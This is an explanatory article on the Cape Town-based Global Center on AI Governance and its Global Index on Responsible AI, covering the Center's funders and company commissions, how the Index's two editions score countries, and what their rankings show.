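# The Global Center on AI Governance and the Global Index on Responsible AI

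## What is the Global Center on AI Governance, and who pays for it?

The Global Center on AI Governance is a think tank in Cape Town, South Africa. It studies how countries govern artificial intelligence (AI), especially how Africa and other poorer regions can have a say in the rules. Rachel Adams, a researcher on human rights and technology, founded the Center and is its chief executive. Its staff write research papers, advise governments and run short courses with South African universities. Its best-known product is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries on what they do to govern AI in line with human rights. The first edition (June 2024) covered 138 countries and the second (July 2026) covered 135.

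The Index is a composite index, meaning a single score that combines many separate measurements, each with a weight chosen by its makers, as in a university league table. It tries to measure "responsible AI", a term with no fixed meaning. In *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*, the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the Canadian public body that has paid for much of the work, defines responsible AI solely by human rights: people must design, build, use and govern it in a way that "respects and protects all human rights". AI4D, the aid programme behind the second edition, has a looser definition, under which AI should be safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable. Neither definition is based on how many models a country builds or how much money its start-ups raise, and the Center presents the Index as an alternative to rankings of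 innovation and investment.

IDRC argued for a worldwide measure in *Global Index on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, its description of the first grant, because countries had agreed on AI principles but there was no good way to tell which were acting on them. It was also concerned about people who already face discrimination, such as women, LGBTQI+ communities and ethnic minorities. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, already had AI principles when the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The Index draws on this recommendation, which is not legally binding. In it, UNESCO asks states, among other things, to go through a Readiness Assessment Methodology, a structured review of a country's laws, institutions and skills that ends in a list of what is missing.

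Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, called the Index "a wonderful tool" that supports the Recommendation by producing data on what countries have done. The Center quoted her in its founding press release, *Launch of a New Center on Equitable AI Governance* (2024). Center staff have led UNESCO readiness assessments in nine countries in southern and eastern Africa, and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, the philosopher who chaired the group that drafted the Recommendation, sits on the Center's advisory board.

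### Origins

The Index is older than the Center. Adams started it at Research ICT Africa, another South African think tank, where she was principal researcher. IDRC (2022) dates the launch to 2021, under the Data for Development Network, which Research ICT Africa led. While there, Adams also headed the African Observatory on Responsible AI, now the Center's other flagship project, and directed a "Just AI Centre", according to a biography from APRI, a think tank on African policy. AI4D records CAD 1,247,800 in funding for the Just AI Centre. South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council also lists the Observatory as one of its own projects, with Adams in charge, in *African Observatory on responsible AI*. Adams therefore seems to have led the Observatory at three institutions: Research ICT Africa, the Human Sciences Research Council and the Center.

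During 2022 the Index team settled on a method, tested it in 10 countries and recruited 11 regional hubs, local organisations that would support data collection in their regions, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2022). The Forum is an annual meeting in France of governments, companies, foundations and charities. That November its jury picked the Index as one of ten projects for its Scale-up Program, as the Forum announced in *Discover the 10 Scale-up Projects to be Supported in 2023* (2022). People connected with the Index often mention this prize, which gave the winners a year of mentoring, consulting and peer learning, but no money. Ramos was one of that year's mentors, which gives some context for her later praise. The Forum's director general, Justin Vaïsse, later wrote the foreword to the Index's first edition, as the Forum noted in *The largest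 study on responsible AI is out* (2024).

IDRC expected the first edition in 2023. It came out in June 2024, and by then the project had changed hands.

Sources disagree about when the Center began, but early 2024 is the better date. In the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), co-founders Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke write that they set out to build it "in early 2024", and they treat 2024 as its first year of operation. The press release is dated 16 May 2024, and the Center's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) calls 2025/26 the second year. A July 2023 page from one of the regional hubs, the Georgian organisation IDFI, also fits a 2024 start. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2023) still describes the Index as a project of Research ICT Africa, and names Research ICT Africa as the donor of the hub's USD 54,470 budget. The Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Rachel Adams*,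 a speaker's biography from a conference at Oxford, gives 2023, which may refer to planning or to a legal registration that came before any work.

### Leadership and staff

Adams has degrees in English literature, international human rights law and philosophy. She turned her doctorate into a book on transparency in law. Her later book, *The New Empire of AI* (2024), sets out her argument about AI and global inequality. Adeleke, the executive director, is a lawyer with a doctorate in international investment law and human rights from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He did postdoctoral research at Columbia and Harvard. He runs the Observatory and researches data protection, transparency and the accountability of companies.

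Both now hold university jobs outside Africa, but Adams still seems to run the Center. In January 2026 she became Research Professor and Executive Director at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge where she already had a post. The University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* advertised the job as cover for a colleague, three days a week (0.6 of full time) for one year from 1 January 2026. If Adams took the job on those terms, it ends in December 2026. Cambridge's announcement, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, still calls her founder and CEO of the Center, and she signed the 2025/26 annual report as chief executive.

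Adeleke signed the same report as executive director. In August 2025 he became an assistant professor at the Sobey School of Business at Saint Mary's University in Nova Scotia, Canada. MDR Strategy's *AI in Regulation Conference 2026* (2026) lists his subject there as commercial law. He is also a human rights commissioner in Nova Scotia and an associate professor at the Witwatersrand law school. Adams and Adeleke still lead the Center together, though each has at least one other job, and the staff is spread over several countries.

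The Global Center on AI Governance had a small staff of 13 people in 2025/26. For the second edition of the Index, it brought in more than 150 outside researchers, chosen from over 1,000 applicants, to collect and check evidence country by country. The formal board, which oversees the management, has three directors. Two of them, Adams and Adeleke, also manage the Center. The third is Crain Soudien, an emeritus professor of education at the University of Cape Town. The Center set up an international advisory board in 2025/26, but such boards normally have no power to overrule anyone.

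### Who pays

Public money from Canada and Britain funds the Center's main projects. For the first edition of the Index, IDRC and Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, provided CAD 2,998,974 over 27 months. The IDRC grant also covered a small-grants scheme for researchers in poorer countries, so the figure overstates what the ranking cost. IDRC names the US Agency for International Development (USAID) as a third funder but gives no amount. It also mentions support from France through the Paris Peace Forum, presumably the mentoring. The Center named USAID as a backer at its launch in May 2024, but neither annual report lists the agency as a funder, perhaps because its money reached the Index while Research ICT Africa still ran it.

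Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a programme that IDRC runs with Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, funded the second edition of the Index. AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* describes a consortium of the Center, the non-profit East-West Management Institute and ten regional hubs, but does not give the size of the grant. AI4D also funds the Center's other two largest projects, the Observatory and the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Center leads with the University of Cape Town.

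AI4D is a large programme, but published figures for its funding vary. Its timeline lists a partnership of £38 million (CAD 68 million), announced in 2023. A later description of the programme gives CAD 100 million over five years, to 2029, and IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025) gives a total of CAD 110 million. The differences probably reflect new contributions and different ways of counting. The money goes to projects in many countries, and the Center's share can't be worked out from these totals.

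The other funders have mostly paid for single pieces of work:

- The Gates Foundation appointed the Center to lead a group of experts supporting 50 projects that used generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) on problems in poorer countries. The foundation awarded those projects over US$7.5 million. That figure is easy to mistake for the Center's fee, which is a separate and unstated amount.
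- Luminate, a philanthropic funder, paid for a report on technology and justice in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa.
- The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, commissioned a study of technology policy and democracy in five African countries.
- GIZ, the German government's development agency, backs a network of African and Asian policymakers for which the Center acts as secretariat. It is also funding a study of whether enforceable AI laws are feasible in Africa, with Kenya as the test case.

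South Africa's Department of Science, Technology and Innovation is listed as a funder for 2025/26, but no project is listed for it. Neither annual report includes accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the Center's income comes from any of these funders, or how badly the Center would be affected if AI4D ended in 2029 and nothing replaced it.

### Work for Google and Meta

Two of the largest AI companies have also commissioned work. Meta was the first. In 2024 it asked the Center for a study of the state of AI in Africa, covering opportunities, economic trends and existing rules. Three policy briefs came with the study. Two dealt with open-source AI, meaning models that a developer releases for others to run and modify, and one of these was titled *Strengthening Africa's AI Ecosystem through Open Source Innovation and Policy Alignment*. Meta had a clear interest in the subject, since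 it was then giving away its Llama models and arguing against rules that would restrict the practice. In February 2025 the Center also published a piece on the other side of the question, *The Global Security Risks of Open-Source AI Models*, by Samuel Segun, one of its researchers. Later, Meta's public policy team for Africa, the Middle East and Turkey commissioned a report on how countries in that region could align their approaches to AI governance.

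Google's commissions in 2025 dealt more directly with regulation. The Center drew up model frameworks for data standards, cross-border cooperation on data protection, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. It also designed a training toolkit and playbook for Africa's data protection authorities, with a pilot for South Africa's Information Regulator. These authorities would investigate Google if it misused personal data. Good training may well help them do that, and many of them are short of money for it. Still, Google paid for part of its own regulators' training, and a reader of the playbook would want to know that. Google also supported the first run of the Center's course on the economics of AI in Africa. Their next joint project is a series of events on what South Africa's national AI policy should prioritize, while the Center is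 also helping the South African government write its AI strategy.

The Global Center on AI Governance has been open about its commissions from technology companies but inconsistent in how it labels those companies. It listed Meta as both a partner and a funder for 2024/25. Its 2025/26 report lists Meta and Google only as partners, although the text describes each as having commissioned work. On its own, the 2025/26 funder list suggests that no technology company paid the Center, but the word "commissioned" suggests otherwise. Ololade Shyllon, who directs Meta's privacy and data policy in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey, also sits on the Center's advisory board, as does a vice president of the software company SAS.

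Adams describes the Center as "rigorous, independent, globally connected", and the editors of its online magazine, *The Algorithmic Review*, promise intellectual independence over promotional or paid content. These are statements of intent, and neither annual report has a section on conflicts of interest that would explain, for instance, whether a company can see or change a report before publication. The Global Index on Responsible AI (2024) carries a disclaimer that mainly protects the funders, stating that the report's views are not necessarily those of IDRC, the Canadian government or USAID, and that any errors belong to the project alone.

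The Index scores governments, so its government funders have a more direct conflict of interest than Google and Meta do. Any influence the companies have would be on the Center's policy advice or on general ideas about what good regulation looks like. No evidence has emerged that a funder ever received a more lenient score. As its main safeguard, the Center has outside researchers gather the evidence and undertook to release all of it as open data with the second edition, so that sceptics can check a country's score against the documents behind it.

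## How does the Index turn evidence about a country into a score?

For each country in the Index, one researcher looks for public documents about the country and answers a long questionnaire about them. Reviewers check the answers, and the Index team converts them into numbers. The 2024 and 2026 editions both followed this process but used different formulas to combine the numbers, so a country's scores in the two editions are not directly comparable.

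### The first edition

The survey for the first edition had 1,862 questions, according to the 2024 report of the Global Index on Responsible AI. It covered 19 subjects, or "thematic areas", such as children's rights and public procurement, with 98 questions on each. In each area the 138 researchers looked for three kinds of evidence, which the Index calls pillars:

- government frameworks, meaning national laws, regulations, policies, strategies or guidelines that address AI
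- government actions, such as carrying out a framework, or starting a programme where no framework exists
- initiatives by non-state actors, meaning universities, civil society groups and companies

When the Paris Peace Forum wrote of "57 indicators", it was presumably multiplying 19 areas by three pillars.

The team scored each area on each pillar and averaged the results into three pillar scores between 0 and 100. It then multiplied each pillar score by a coefficient that reflected how well the country was governed in general. The coefficients came from World Bank and Freedom House data on the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness, corruption, and freedom of expression and association. If two countries had passed the same AI law, the one with better courts and regulators would have scored higher for it.

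The Index team did not measure whether any AI law worked, and used the general quality of government as a stand-in. This relies on the reasonable guess that a state which enforces its other laws will enforce its AI laws too. *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), by LIRNEasia, the Index's partner organisation in Sri Lanka, therefore goes too far when it describes the result as "a precise reflection of the effectiveness of each pillar".

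The coefficients also fit badly with Adams's original plan. In Africa Portal (2023) she proposed judging countries by "progressive realisation", the principle in human rights law that a state must do as much as its resources allow. A poor country that achieved a lot with little money would do well by that standard, but the coefficients tended to put it at a disadvantage because poorer states usually get lower marks for government effectiveness.

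Georgia shows how the final sum worked. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (2024) gives the country 28.30 for government frameworks, 7.93 for government actions and 16.69 for non-state actors. With weights of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, these produce its published score:

0.4 × 28.30 + 0.4 × 7.93 + 0.2 × 16.69 = 17.83

The even split between frameworks and actions is an inference. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI: Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, confirm only that the two government pillars together had 80 per cent of the weight and non-state actors had 20. With those weights, Georgia's total comes out right only if the 80 is split evenly. The Index's core team chose the weights through a "budget allocation exercise", in which members divided 100 points among the pillars.

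Georgia's score of 28.30 was based on little evidence. The country had no national AI policy, and its main document was an order from the president of the National Bank about managing the risks of statistical and machine-learning models. The order applied only to banking and finance, yet it addressed five of the nine thematic areas under AI governance. IDFI also cites the data protection law, which lets people contest automated decisions but doesn't mention AI. Counting that law seems fair, though a stricter researcher might have left it out.

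### Following a national AI strategy through the second edition

Suppose a government publishes a national AI strategy with a passage about children. In the second edition, the country's researcher enters it under Children's Rights, one of 17 policy "indicators" (the new name for thematic areas). The researcher reads the strategy in its original language, archives a copy, and answers questions in English about its legal force, scope and contents, giving reasons for each answer.

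A country coordinator or regional supervisor then checks that the entry is complete and looks for missing evidence. Next, a global reviewer compares the answers with the documents and can return the questionnaire several times. Finally, a central team looks for inconsistencies between countries. Researchers and reviewers take difficult questions to a shared forum so the same problem gets the same answer in every country. The survey system records every comment and correction.

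The strategy then earns points, up to a maximum of 16:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 for a binding law, 7 for a guideline, 1 for a draft; a non-binding strategy seems to earn 10 |
| Applies across sectors | 1 |
| Government consulted stakeholders | 1 |
| Provides for a responsible body, a plan, a budget and monitoring | up to 1 |
| Covers the themes listed for the indicator | up to 1 |

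Suppose the strategy is non-binding, applies to all sectors and followed a public consultation. Suppose it also names a responsible body, includes a plan and monitoring but no budget, and covers half of the listed themes. It would earn 10 + 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 13.25 points. An exemption for defence and security would cut the total by a tenth. The strategy's points would halve if it were the country's only framework on the subject and applied only to the state, or only to everyone else.

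Evidence of implementation comes on top. The researcher can record up to three government initiatives that carry out the strategy, such as a training programme or a new oversight body, and each adds two points. The score for the indicator is therefore:

(framework points + 2 × number of initiatives) ÷ 22 × 100

The imaginary strategy scores 69.3 out of 100 if the researcher finds one initiative and 60.2 if they find none. In the second case, the country has an implementation gap, which is the term *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) uses for a framework with no matching government action.

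This separates promises from practice more clearly than the first edition did, but promises still earn most of the points. A binding law with full marks and no implementation scores 73, while three government programmes without a framework score 27. A short workshop earns the same two points as a permanent regulator, although Adams and colleagues write that training courses and workshops are "not substitutes for durable governance institutions". Turning the strategy into a binding law would add only about two points out of 22, even though the shortage of binding rules is one of the main complaints in the 2026 report.

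Another oddity is that a second framework on the same subject can lower a country's score, because the team averages the two. A country with a law worth the full 16 points gets 12.5 if the researcher also records a guideline worth nine.

### From indicators to a final score

The second edition has 38 indicators. The team arranges 37 of them in a grid of five subject groups, called dimensions, and three new pillars:

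| Dimension | AI Policy | Civil Society Engagement | Enabling Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and Diversity | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ethics and Sustainability | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Labour and Skills | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Trust and Safety | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI Use in Public Service | 3 | 1 | 3 |

AI Policy merges the old pillars for government frameworks and government actions. For Civil Society Engagement, researchers record up to six initiatives, such as research, lawsuits or campaigns, in each of the first four dimensions and score them by how many of the dimension's subjects they address. In the fifth, they look at whether the government lets civil society groups take part in AI policy. The 15 measures in Enabling Conditions come from outside datasets and include the rule of law, cybersecurity and the price of a phone for the poorest 40 per cent.

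The team averages the indicators in each cell of the grid and then combines the cells:

Dimension score = 0.6 × AI Policy + 0.1 × Civil Society Engagement + 0.3 × Enabling Conditions

The raw country score is the plain average of the five dimension scores. The imaginary strategy's 69.3 for Children's Rights would add about 2.8 points to the country's raw score. A broad strategy can earn points under many other indicators.

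Enabling Conditions took the place of the coefficients, and the change is larger than it looks. A multiplier can only scale up or down what a country has already earned, so a country with no AI evidence stays at zero. Under the new formula, general conditions add points of their own. Kosovo scored zero for AI Policy and still received 18.59 overall, nearly all of it from Enabling Conditions. Georgia's second score depends on them too:

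0.6 × 20.33 + 0.1 × 5.64 + 0.3 × 65.55 = 32.43

About 19.7 of those points come from Enabling Conditions, so the rise from 17.83 is not evidence that Georgia governs AI better than it did. The average country also gets much of its score from outside AI Policy. The published averages imply that AI Policy supplies only about 17 of that country's 36 points before penalties, despite having 60 per cent of the weight.

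Some of the resulting weights are hard to defend. The share of electricity a country gets from low-carbon sources makes up 3 per cent of the raw score, as much as everything its government does about fairness and discrimination in AI. A country with large hydroelectric dams gains from this even if its government has never considered AI's environmental effects. Adeleke and colleagues argue that the new pillar makes the scores easier to interpret and recognises that good AI governance depends on wider institutions. The pillar is at least easier to see than the earlier coefficient, because the Center publishes each pillar score and a reader interested only in AI Policy can look at that score alone.

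### The penalty for misuse

The 38th indicator lowers a country's score if its government has used AI in ways the Index considers unacceptable. Researchers look for credible reports in seven categories, including biometric surveillance, social scoring, discriminatory public services and AI weapons, and can record at most one case in each. They found cases in 35 countries. The Index multiplies the raw score by 0.96 for a case in one category, 0.93 for cases in two, 0.91 for three, and 0.90 for four or more.

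The Netherlands would have come first without this rule. Its raw score was 77.23, against 75.26 for Norway, but the 0.90 multiplier lowered it to 69.51 and put the country in fifth place. China's published figures imply that the same multiplier lowered its score from 48.42 to 43.58. Because the cut is proportional to the raw score, the Netherlands lost 7.7 points and China lost 4.8.

Adams and colleagues accept that the penalty may not reflect how serious or widespread the misuse is. They also warn of detection bias, since journalists and campaigners can expose misuse more easily in an open country than in a repressive one. Capping the penalty at 10 per cent limits the effect of this bias, but it also means that a government can use AI for repression with little effect on its country's score.

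### How sturdy are the ranks?

Other weights and scales would often have been just as reasonable. The second edition underwent what Adeleke and colleagues call an independent statistical "pre-audit" to test how much these choices mattered. It used an adapted version of a tool from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Adeleke and colleagues do not name the auditor. Daniela Benavente, one of Adeleke's co-authors, helped write the tool's user guide, and Adams and colleagues thank her for "statistical review of the Index". If she ran the pre-audit, she was well qualified to do so but not independent.

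The pre-audit recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. Most came from combining seven methods of putting indicators on a common scale with three sets of weights (the Index's own, equal and random) and two kinds of average. The Index uses the ordinary arithmetic average, in which a high score on one pillar can make up for a low score on another. The alternative, a geometric average, favours countries with balanced scores. Five further methods used only the order of countries, not how far apart their scores were.

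Ranks changed little at the top and bottom but more in the middle. Even in the "linear" versions, which stay closest to the Index's own method, only about a third of countries moved five places or fewer, and about two-thirds moved ten or fewer. Geometric averages changed the ranking most, especially with equal weights, because so many countries have zeros in the survey data.

The Center publishes a range of plausible ranks for each country. The ranges come from 15 versions of the Index that use ordinary averages, with each country's best and worst results removed, so they leave out the harshest tests. Some ranges are still wide. South Africa ranks 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th, and China ranks 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd. South Africa probably gains a lot when all pillars count equally, because it scored only 10.81 for AI Policy but 43.73 for Civil Society Engagement.

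Missing data had a larger effect on a few countries and territories. The team filled gaps in the outside datasets with older figures or with averages for countries of similar region and income. Palestine lacked eight of the 15 measures and Kosovo seven. When the pre-audit replaced the estimates with zeros, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by ten or more positions in the ranking.

Adeleke and colleagues report no change to the scoring in response to any of this. The pre-audit found that the fairness indicator was partly redundant because it closely tracked its dimension's score (a correlation of 0.93). It also found that the team could have moved some of the indicator's weight to environmental impact. The team kept equal weights because they were simpler and easier to communicate. It hopes to give civil society a weight of more than 10 per cent in future editions, once it has better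 data.

### One researcher and the public record

The pre-audit tested the arithmetic but did not check the evidence, so if a researcher missed a regulation, none of the 47 versions of the ranking accounted for it.

Reviewers can catch mistakes in what a researcher submits, for example by opening a law to check whether it is binding. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reviewer would have to search for evidence from another country's ministries, often in a language they do not read. Regional supervisors are also expected to check for omissions, and they may know where to look. However, Adeleke and colleagues report no test in which two people scored the same country separately, which would have shown how much a score depends on who the researcher is.

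The researchers agreed on a common approach to European Union law. One of them led an assessment, discussed with the others, that accepted the EU's AI Act, Digital Services Act and data protection regulation as binding national frameworks under ten indicators. This was sensible, since these laws bind member states, and it kept the scores consistent. However, the decision is disputable, and it affects all 21 EU countries in the second edition.

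Because the Index relies on public evidence, a government that publishes everything gives its researcher more to count than one that does the same work without publicizing it. Openness can also lower a country's score, because the penalty for misuse depends on published cases. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge both effects, but the formula doesn't correct for either.

Published figures for the size of the dataset differ. The 2026 report counts 68,138 data points, covering 376 frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 civil society initiatives. Shortly before the launch, the Global Center on AI Governance wrote of "more than 100,000 data points" in its annual report. The outside datasets can't explain the difference, since their 15 measures for 135 countries add only about 2,000 data points. Perhaps the larger figure included material that reviewers later removed. The smaller figure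 is safer to use because it was published with the finished results. The promised open data is now in a public repository, along with the scoring script.

### What the Index does not measure

A high score does not mean that a country's AI rules work. Adeleke and colleagues state that the Index does not assess whether measures achieve their aims or how AI systems affect people's rights and lives. Initiatives show that a government has acted on a framework, but a regulator would count as an initiative even if it never investigated anyone.

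Neither edition assesses individual AI systems or the conduct of the companies that build them. The first edition did count companies' own initiatives on responsible AI and the work of universities, but the second dropped both, mainly to save the researchers' time.

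## What have the two editions found, and how should the rankings be read?

Most governments scored badly in both editions. In the first, 67 per cent of the 138 countries scored 25 or less out of 100. Thirty-nine per cent had a national AI strategy, and only 24 countries had a framework that dealt with gender and AI. In the second, the average score was about 35. Norway came first with 75.26, and all of the top ten were European. Brazil, 11th with 63.30, had the highest score in the Global South. South Sudan came last with 4.04.

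Adams and colleagues report average scores of 55 for the Global North and 27 for the Global South. Africa had the lowest regional average, at just under 22. By the published scores, seven of its 39 countries were above the world average, Côte d'Ivoire by only a fraction of a point. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the press release for the launch, gives the number as six. It also gives Norway 74.66, and slightly different scores for the Netherlands and Canada, perhaps from an earlier version of the data. The full report's scores are safer to quote.

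First place also depends on which countries took part. Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Russia are missing from the second edition. The Center chose countries where it had partners and could recruit a suitable researcher.

### Promises and practice

The researchers found evidence of implementation for 55 per cent of active frameworks, and much of that evidence is thin. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops to carry out a framework, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. (Elsewhere in the same report these last two figures are 29 and 25. There are several small mismatches of this kind, none of them large enough to change the findings.)

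Governments are especially reluctant to be open about their own AI. About 58 per cent of countries have a framework on transparency in AI, but only 18 per cent require the state to disclose the algorithms it uses, and none of those are in Africa or the Caribbean. Canada is one of the exceptions, and its federal departments must publish information about automated systems that help decide individual cases. Without such a rule, someone who is refused a benefit may never learn that an algorithm was involved, and so may not know to challenge it.

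Researchers also found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries. More than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. The countries include Canada and Germany as well as Belarus and Myanmar.

Governments would generally rather teach people about AI than restrict it:

- **Children:** 106 countries have done something about AI literacy. Only 55 have a framework on children's rights and AI, and 27 of those show evidence of implementation.
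- **Labour:** 72 countries have frameworks on retraining workers, against 39 on protecting them. Only Mexico, Singapore, Uruguay and Chile address workers' right to organise over changes that AI brings. Under a 2025 law in Uruguay, people who work through digital platforms can get a written explanation of an automated decision to suspend them.
- **Environment:** 36 countries have a framework on AI's environmental effects, and only six of these frameworks are binding. Viet Nam's standard is unusually specific. For every unit of electricity that reaches the computers, a new data centre must draw less than 1.4 units in total.

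### Is the Global South catching up?

Southern countries have expanded their AI frameworks quickly, but from a low base. The average Southern country covered 2.5 subjects in the first edition and 4.7 in the second, an increase of 83 per cent. (The press release gives 88 per cent, calculated from the rounded averages.) The Northern average rose from 8.2 to 11.1, an increase of 35 per cent.

The gap between North and South grew from 5.7 subjects to 6.4, although the percentages make it look as if the South is catching up. Adams and colleagues also point out that the South accounts for 203 of the 306 new cases in which a country covered a subject. That is about two-thirds of the cases, but the South has nearly three-quarters of the countries. The gap may well narrow in the next edition, partly because only 14 subjects can be compared between editions and the North is running out of subjects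 to add.

The difference in legal force is larger. In the South, 78 per cent of framework cases are non-binding, against 42 per cent in the North. Adams and colleagues counted 76 cases in which protection became enforceable between the editions, 67 in the North and nine in the South. The European Union's AI Act produced 51 of the North's cases. Without those, the North would have 16.

EU members got credit for the Act early. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists its first measures taking effect among the policy news of 2025, and much of the Act was due to apply later. The effect on scores is easy to see in Lithuania, which got 75.36 for Trust and Safety, where EU law counts towards all four policy indicators. It got 28.28 for AI Use in Public Service, where EU law counts towards none. (Adams and colleagues write of 21 EU countries, but only 20 of the countries in their ranking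 are members. The other may be Norway, which follows many EU rules from outside.)

Much Southern policy is non-binding. In his foreword to the 2026 report, Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, blames weak bargaining power, since these governments have to regulate technology that they depend on and cannot replace. Adams and colleagues add that many of them are trying to attract investment. Both explanations are plausible, but Peru shows that a Southern government can still pass binding rules. Its decree of September 2025 covers 13 of the Index's subjects, more than any other binding framework in the South, and requires human rights assessments before AI is used in areas such as hiring and education.

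### Can scores be compared over time?

Total scores can't be compared between the two editions because the formula changed, and Adeleke and colleagues do not compare them. The share of countries scoring 25 or less fell from 67 to 36 per cent, but this does not by itself show rapid progress. Panama, for example, scored 25.56 in 2026, with nearly 20 points from Enabling Conditions and fewer than five from AI Policy.

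The Philippines shows how misleading the totals can be. Its score fell only 2.5 points, from 35.46 in the first edition to 32.98 in the second, but its rank fell 37 places, from 31st to 68th. Its old score would have put it about 64th in the new ranking, so most of the fall would have happened even if its score had not changed. Neither change shows whether the Philippines governs AI worse than it did. Justin Vaïsse, who had once built an index himself, acknowledged this sort of problem in his foreword to the first edition's report, *Responsible AI* (2024). He wrote that index methods are closer to "the famous sausage factory" than to a scientific protocol.

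Some changes between the editions are real, or at least were measured the same way both times. For 130 countries, the team compared whether a framework existed on each of the 14 shared subjects, what type it was and whether it was binding. On that basis, 29 more countries now address gender and AI, about 30 more address AI safety and security, and 15 more have protections for workers. The comparison still required some judgement. For example, the team had to re-sort the first edition's labour evidence into protection and retraining because that edition had treated labour as a single subject.

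Four policy subjects in the second edition have no counterpart in the first: AI literacy, environmental impact, misinformation and violence, and disclosure of government algorithms. Because the last of these is new, the Index can't show whether governments have become more open about their own AI since 2024.

### Why does the Kyrgyz Republic outrank Singapore?

The Kyrgyz Republic, a Central Asian country of about seven million people, came 31st, ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China. All three have far larger AI industries.

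| Country | Rank | Plausible ranks | Score | AI Policy | Civil Society Engagement | Enabling Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz Republic | 31 | 28–37 | 51.64 | 54.75 | 34.15 | 58.43 |
| South Korea | 37 | 37–44 | 47.69 | 42.45 | 12.67 | 76.47 |
| Nigeria | 38 | 36–46 | 45.93 | 51.18 | 26.94 | 41.76 |
| Singapore | 40 | 38–51 | 45.21 | 36.76 | 3.30 | 76.08 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 | 43.58 | 50.90 | 33.27 | 48.51 |

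Much of the Kyrgyz Republic's score seems to come from one law, the Digital Code of 2025. The Code lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. It also requires risk assessments for AI systems, including their environmental effects, and protects children's data. Because the Code is binding and broad, the country scores highly on many indicators. It scored 66.61 for Ethics and Sustainability, the 11th-best result in the world and well above the United States (45.78).

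Singapore has put more effort into practical work. It is spending 70 million Singapore dollars on language models suited to South-East Asia. In 2025 it tested AI systems in ten Asia-Pacific languages and found that their safeguards were easier to break in those languages than in English. Such a test is arguably better evidence of attention to safety than a binding law, but it earns far fewer points. Singapore also lost points on civil society, where it scored close to zero.

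The Kyrgyz Republic ranks above Singapore because the Index rewards written rules, and the Kyrgyz Republic has many of them. Different weights would not have changed the order, since the two countries' ranges of plausible ranks do not overlap. The misuse penalty does not explain the result either, because the Kyrgyz Republic itself lost 4 per cent of its score for one documented type of misuse.

The Code dates from 31 July 2025, two months before the Index stopped collecting evidence, so there was hardly time to apply those rules and see how well they work. The Kyrgyz Republic is also absent from the report's list of Southern countries with any framework or initiative on disclosing government algorithms. Its citizens have a right to contest automated decisions, but the researchers found no rule requiring the government to tell citizens which systems it uses.

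### Nigeria's rise

Nigeria climbed from 80th place to 38th, the highest in Africa, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa's highest-ranked country for Responsible AI*. TechCabal also says the ranking makes the country more attractive to investors.

At least part of the rise is real. Nigeria had no framework on AI safety and security in the first edition and has one now. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2025, and its data protection regulator issued detailed rules that include safeguards for children's data. A government programme that aims to train three million people in technical skills counts as implementation.

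The new method probably helped too. Nigeria's result rests partly on its Data Protection Act, which bars decisions based solely on automated processing. The Act dates from mid-2023, so it already existed when researchers collected evidence for the first edition. The first edition's coefficient for general governance would also have lowered Nigeria's score, since its Enabling Conditions score is the lowest of any country in the top 50.

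Nigeria's weak spot is the state's own use of AI. It scored 63.45 for Trust and Safety, more than the United States, but only 23.65 for AI Use in Public Service. No African country has a framework on disclosing government algorithms or a government initiative on buying AI responsibly. In the headline of *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index*, on the website iAfrica, Whitehead (2026) correctly adds that leading Africa in the index "is not the same as deploying AI". Nigeria could have ranked 38th with very few AI systems in use, or with many bad ones.

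### The September 2025 cut-off

The second edition counts evidence up to 30 September 2025, nine months before it came out. Several of the laws that the report praises were issued shortly before that cutoff. Peru published its decree on 9 September, and Colombia issued its directive on disclosing state algorithms on 30 September.

Kazakhstan, ranked 70th, adopted a dedicated AI law in November 2025, and Viet Nam, ranked 47th, passed one in December, both too late to count in the second edition. Both countries could rise once the laws are included, but the third edition will cover October 2025 to September 2027, so the official ranking will not reflect these laws for some time.

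### What do other indices measure?

The Kyrgyz Republic looks much weaker in the British consultancy Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, reports an overall score of 34.22 out of 100, with 23.67 for the development and spread of AI and 44.29 for infrastructure. Oxford Insights measures how ready a government is to use AI, so a country loses points for having little computing power or industry, neither of which the Center's Index scores.

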